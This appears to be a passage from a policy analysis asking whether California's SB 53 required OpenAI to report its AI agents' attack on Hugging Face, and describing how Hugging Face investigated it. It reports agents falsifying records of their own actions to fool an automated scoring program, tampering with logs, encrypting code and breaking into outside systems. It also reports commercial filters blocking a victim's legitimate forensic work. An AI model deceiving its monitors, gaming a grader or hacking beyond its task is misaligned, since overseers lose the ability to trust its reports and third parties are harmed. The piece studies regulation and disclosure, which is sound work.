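In other cases, journalists reported incidents before the developers disclosed them. Mission Local describes a September Reuters report that tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking. Google confirmed breaches involving its Gemini models the same month, also after press reports. Voluntary disclosure evidently left out a good deal, as California also alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

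### Whether California's law required a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena tested the attack against the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as an injury, and so do not apply. The remaining one concerns deception, and an incident must meet three conditions to qualify:

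- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible, but in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. They thought this condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking and not to see whether its models would deceive it.
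- The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. They considered this the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exclusion covers only tests "designed to elicit this behavior".

The August reports strengthen the case on the first condition. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all of them small trials. But Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automated scoring program. That program belonged to OpenAI, so a lawyer could argue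 that it was part of the company's monitoring.

On the third condition, a court might find it persuasive that OpenAI's own report calls the agents' hacking abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", but the court would still have to connect the incident with a risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. SB 53 therefore arguably, but not clearly, required a report of the Hugging Face attack.

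If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its 15 days ran out on 4 August. Snow gave his view on 10 August, more than two weeks before the evidence of falsified records came out on 26 August, though he may have had information that the public did not. Still, Arnold and Llerena had already objected that the law requires a developer to establish deception and increased risk before it has to report, even though reports are meant to help officials discover them.

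Mission Local says that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic, Meta and German incidents either, though it cites no official ruling on them. This is probably right on the wording of the law. Without a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, only the deception category could apply, and each incident would have to meet all three of its conditions. The case for requiring a report looks especially weak for Anthropic, because its models may not have had to get round any control if a misconfigured test gave them internet access. The same conditions apply to Google's breaches, and breaking into somebody's system does not alone satisfy them. None of these incidents clearly required a report, based on what is publicly known.

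New York's 72-hour deadline would not have helped because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents exactly as California does. A report would not have told the public much either. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a report to California must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report would have been confidential. OpenAI's 37 pages went far beyond these requirements, but OpenAI chose what to include.

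For comparison, KQED cites California's data breach law, which requires a hacked company to reveal that it has lost people's data. Hugging Face could therefore have had a legal duty to tell the public about the attack, while the company whose agents carried it out had none.

Legislators disagree about how badly SB 53 has failed. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, but told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even if nobody is harmed. If a quick report would interfere with stopping an attack, they would accept a simple notice first and a full account later. They also want officials to have the power to investigate, since a company's first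 account will probably leave some questions open.

### What Hugging Face concluded

Hugging Face promptly did what safety advocates ask of AI developers. Three days after shutting the agents out, it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which describes what they reached and how they got in. It had already told law enforcement, and it published before finding out whether customers' data was affected.

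Hugging Face used an open-weight model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face says that the AI analysis took hours instead of days, and that none of the attackers' data or the stolen credentials left its systems. In a later, more detailed account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), it says that the model also helped decipher most of the code that the agents had encrypted.

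Published weights helped Hugging Face find out what OpenAI's models had done, though they gave the public no information about those models. This is good evidence that defenders need capable models of their own, as claimed in the open letter on open-weight models that appeared three days after OpenAI's announcement. It is weaker evidence for releasing every model, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, and a victim without Hugging Face's hardware and expertise might not be able to run it.

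Hugging Face concludes that defenders should choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, goes further in a comment that OpenAI published with its announcement, saying that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." His company's business depends on open models, but the attack is a reasonable example to support his point.

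OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This might solve the filter problem for companies approved before they are attacked, but they would still have to send their attack logs to an AI company. In Hugging Face's case, that company would have been OpenAI, whose agents had broken in.
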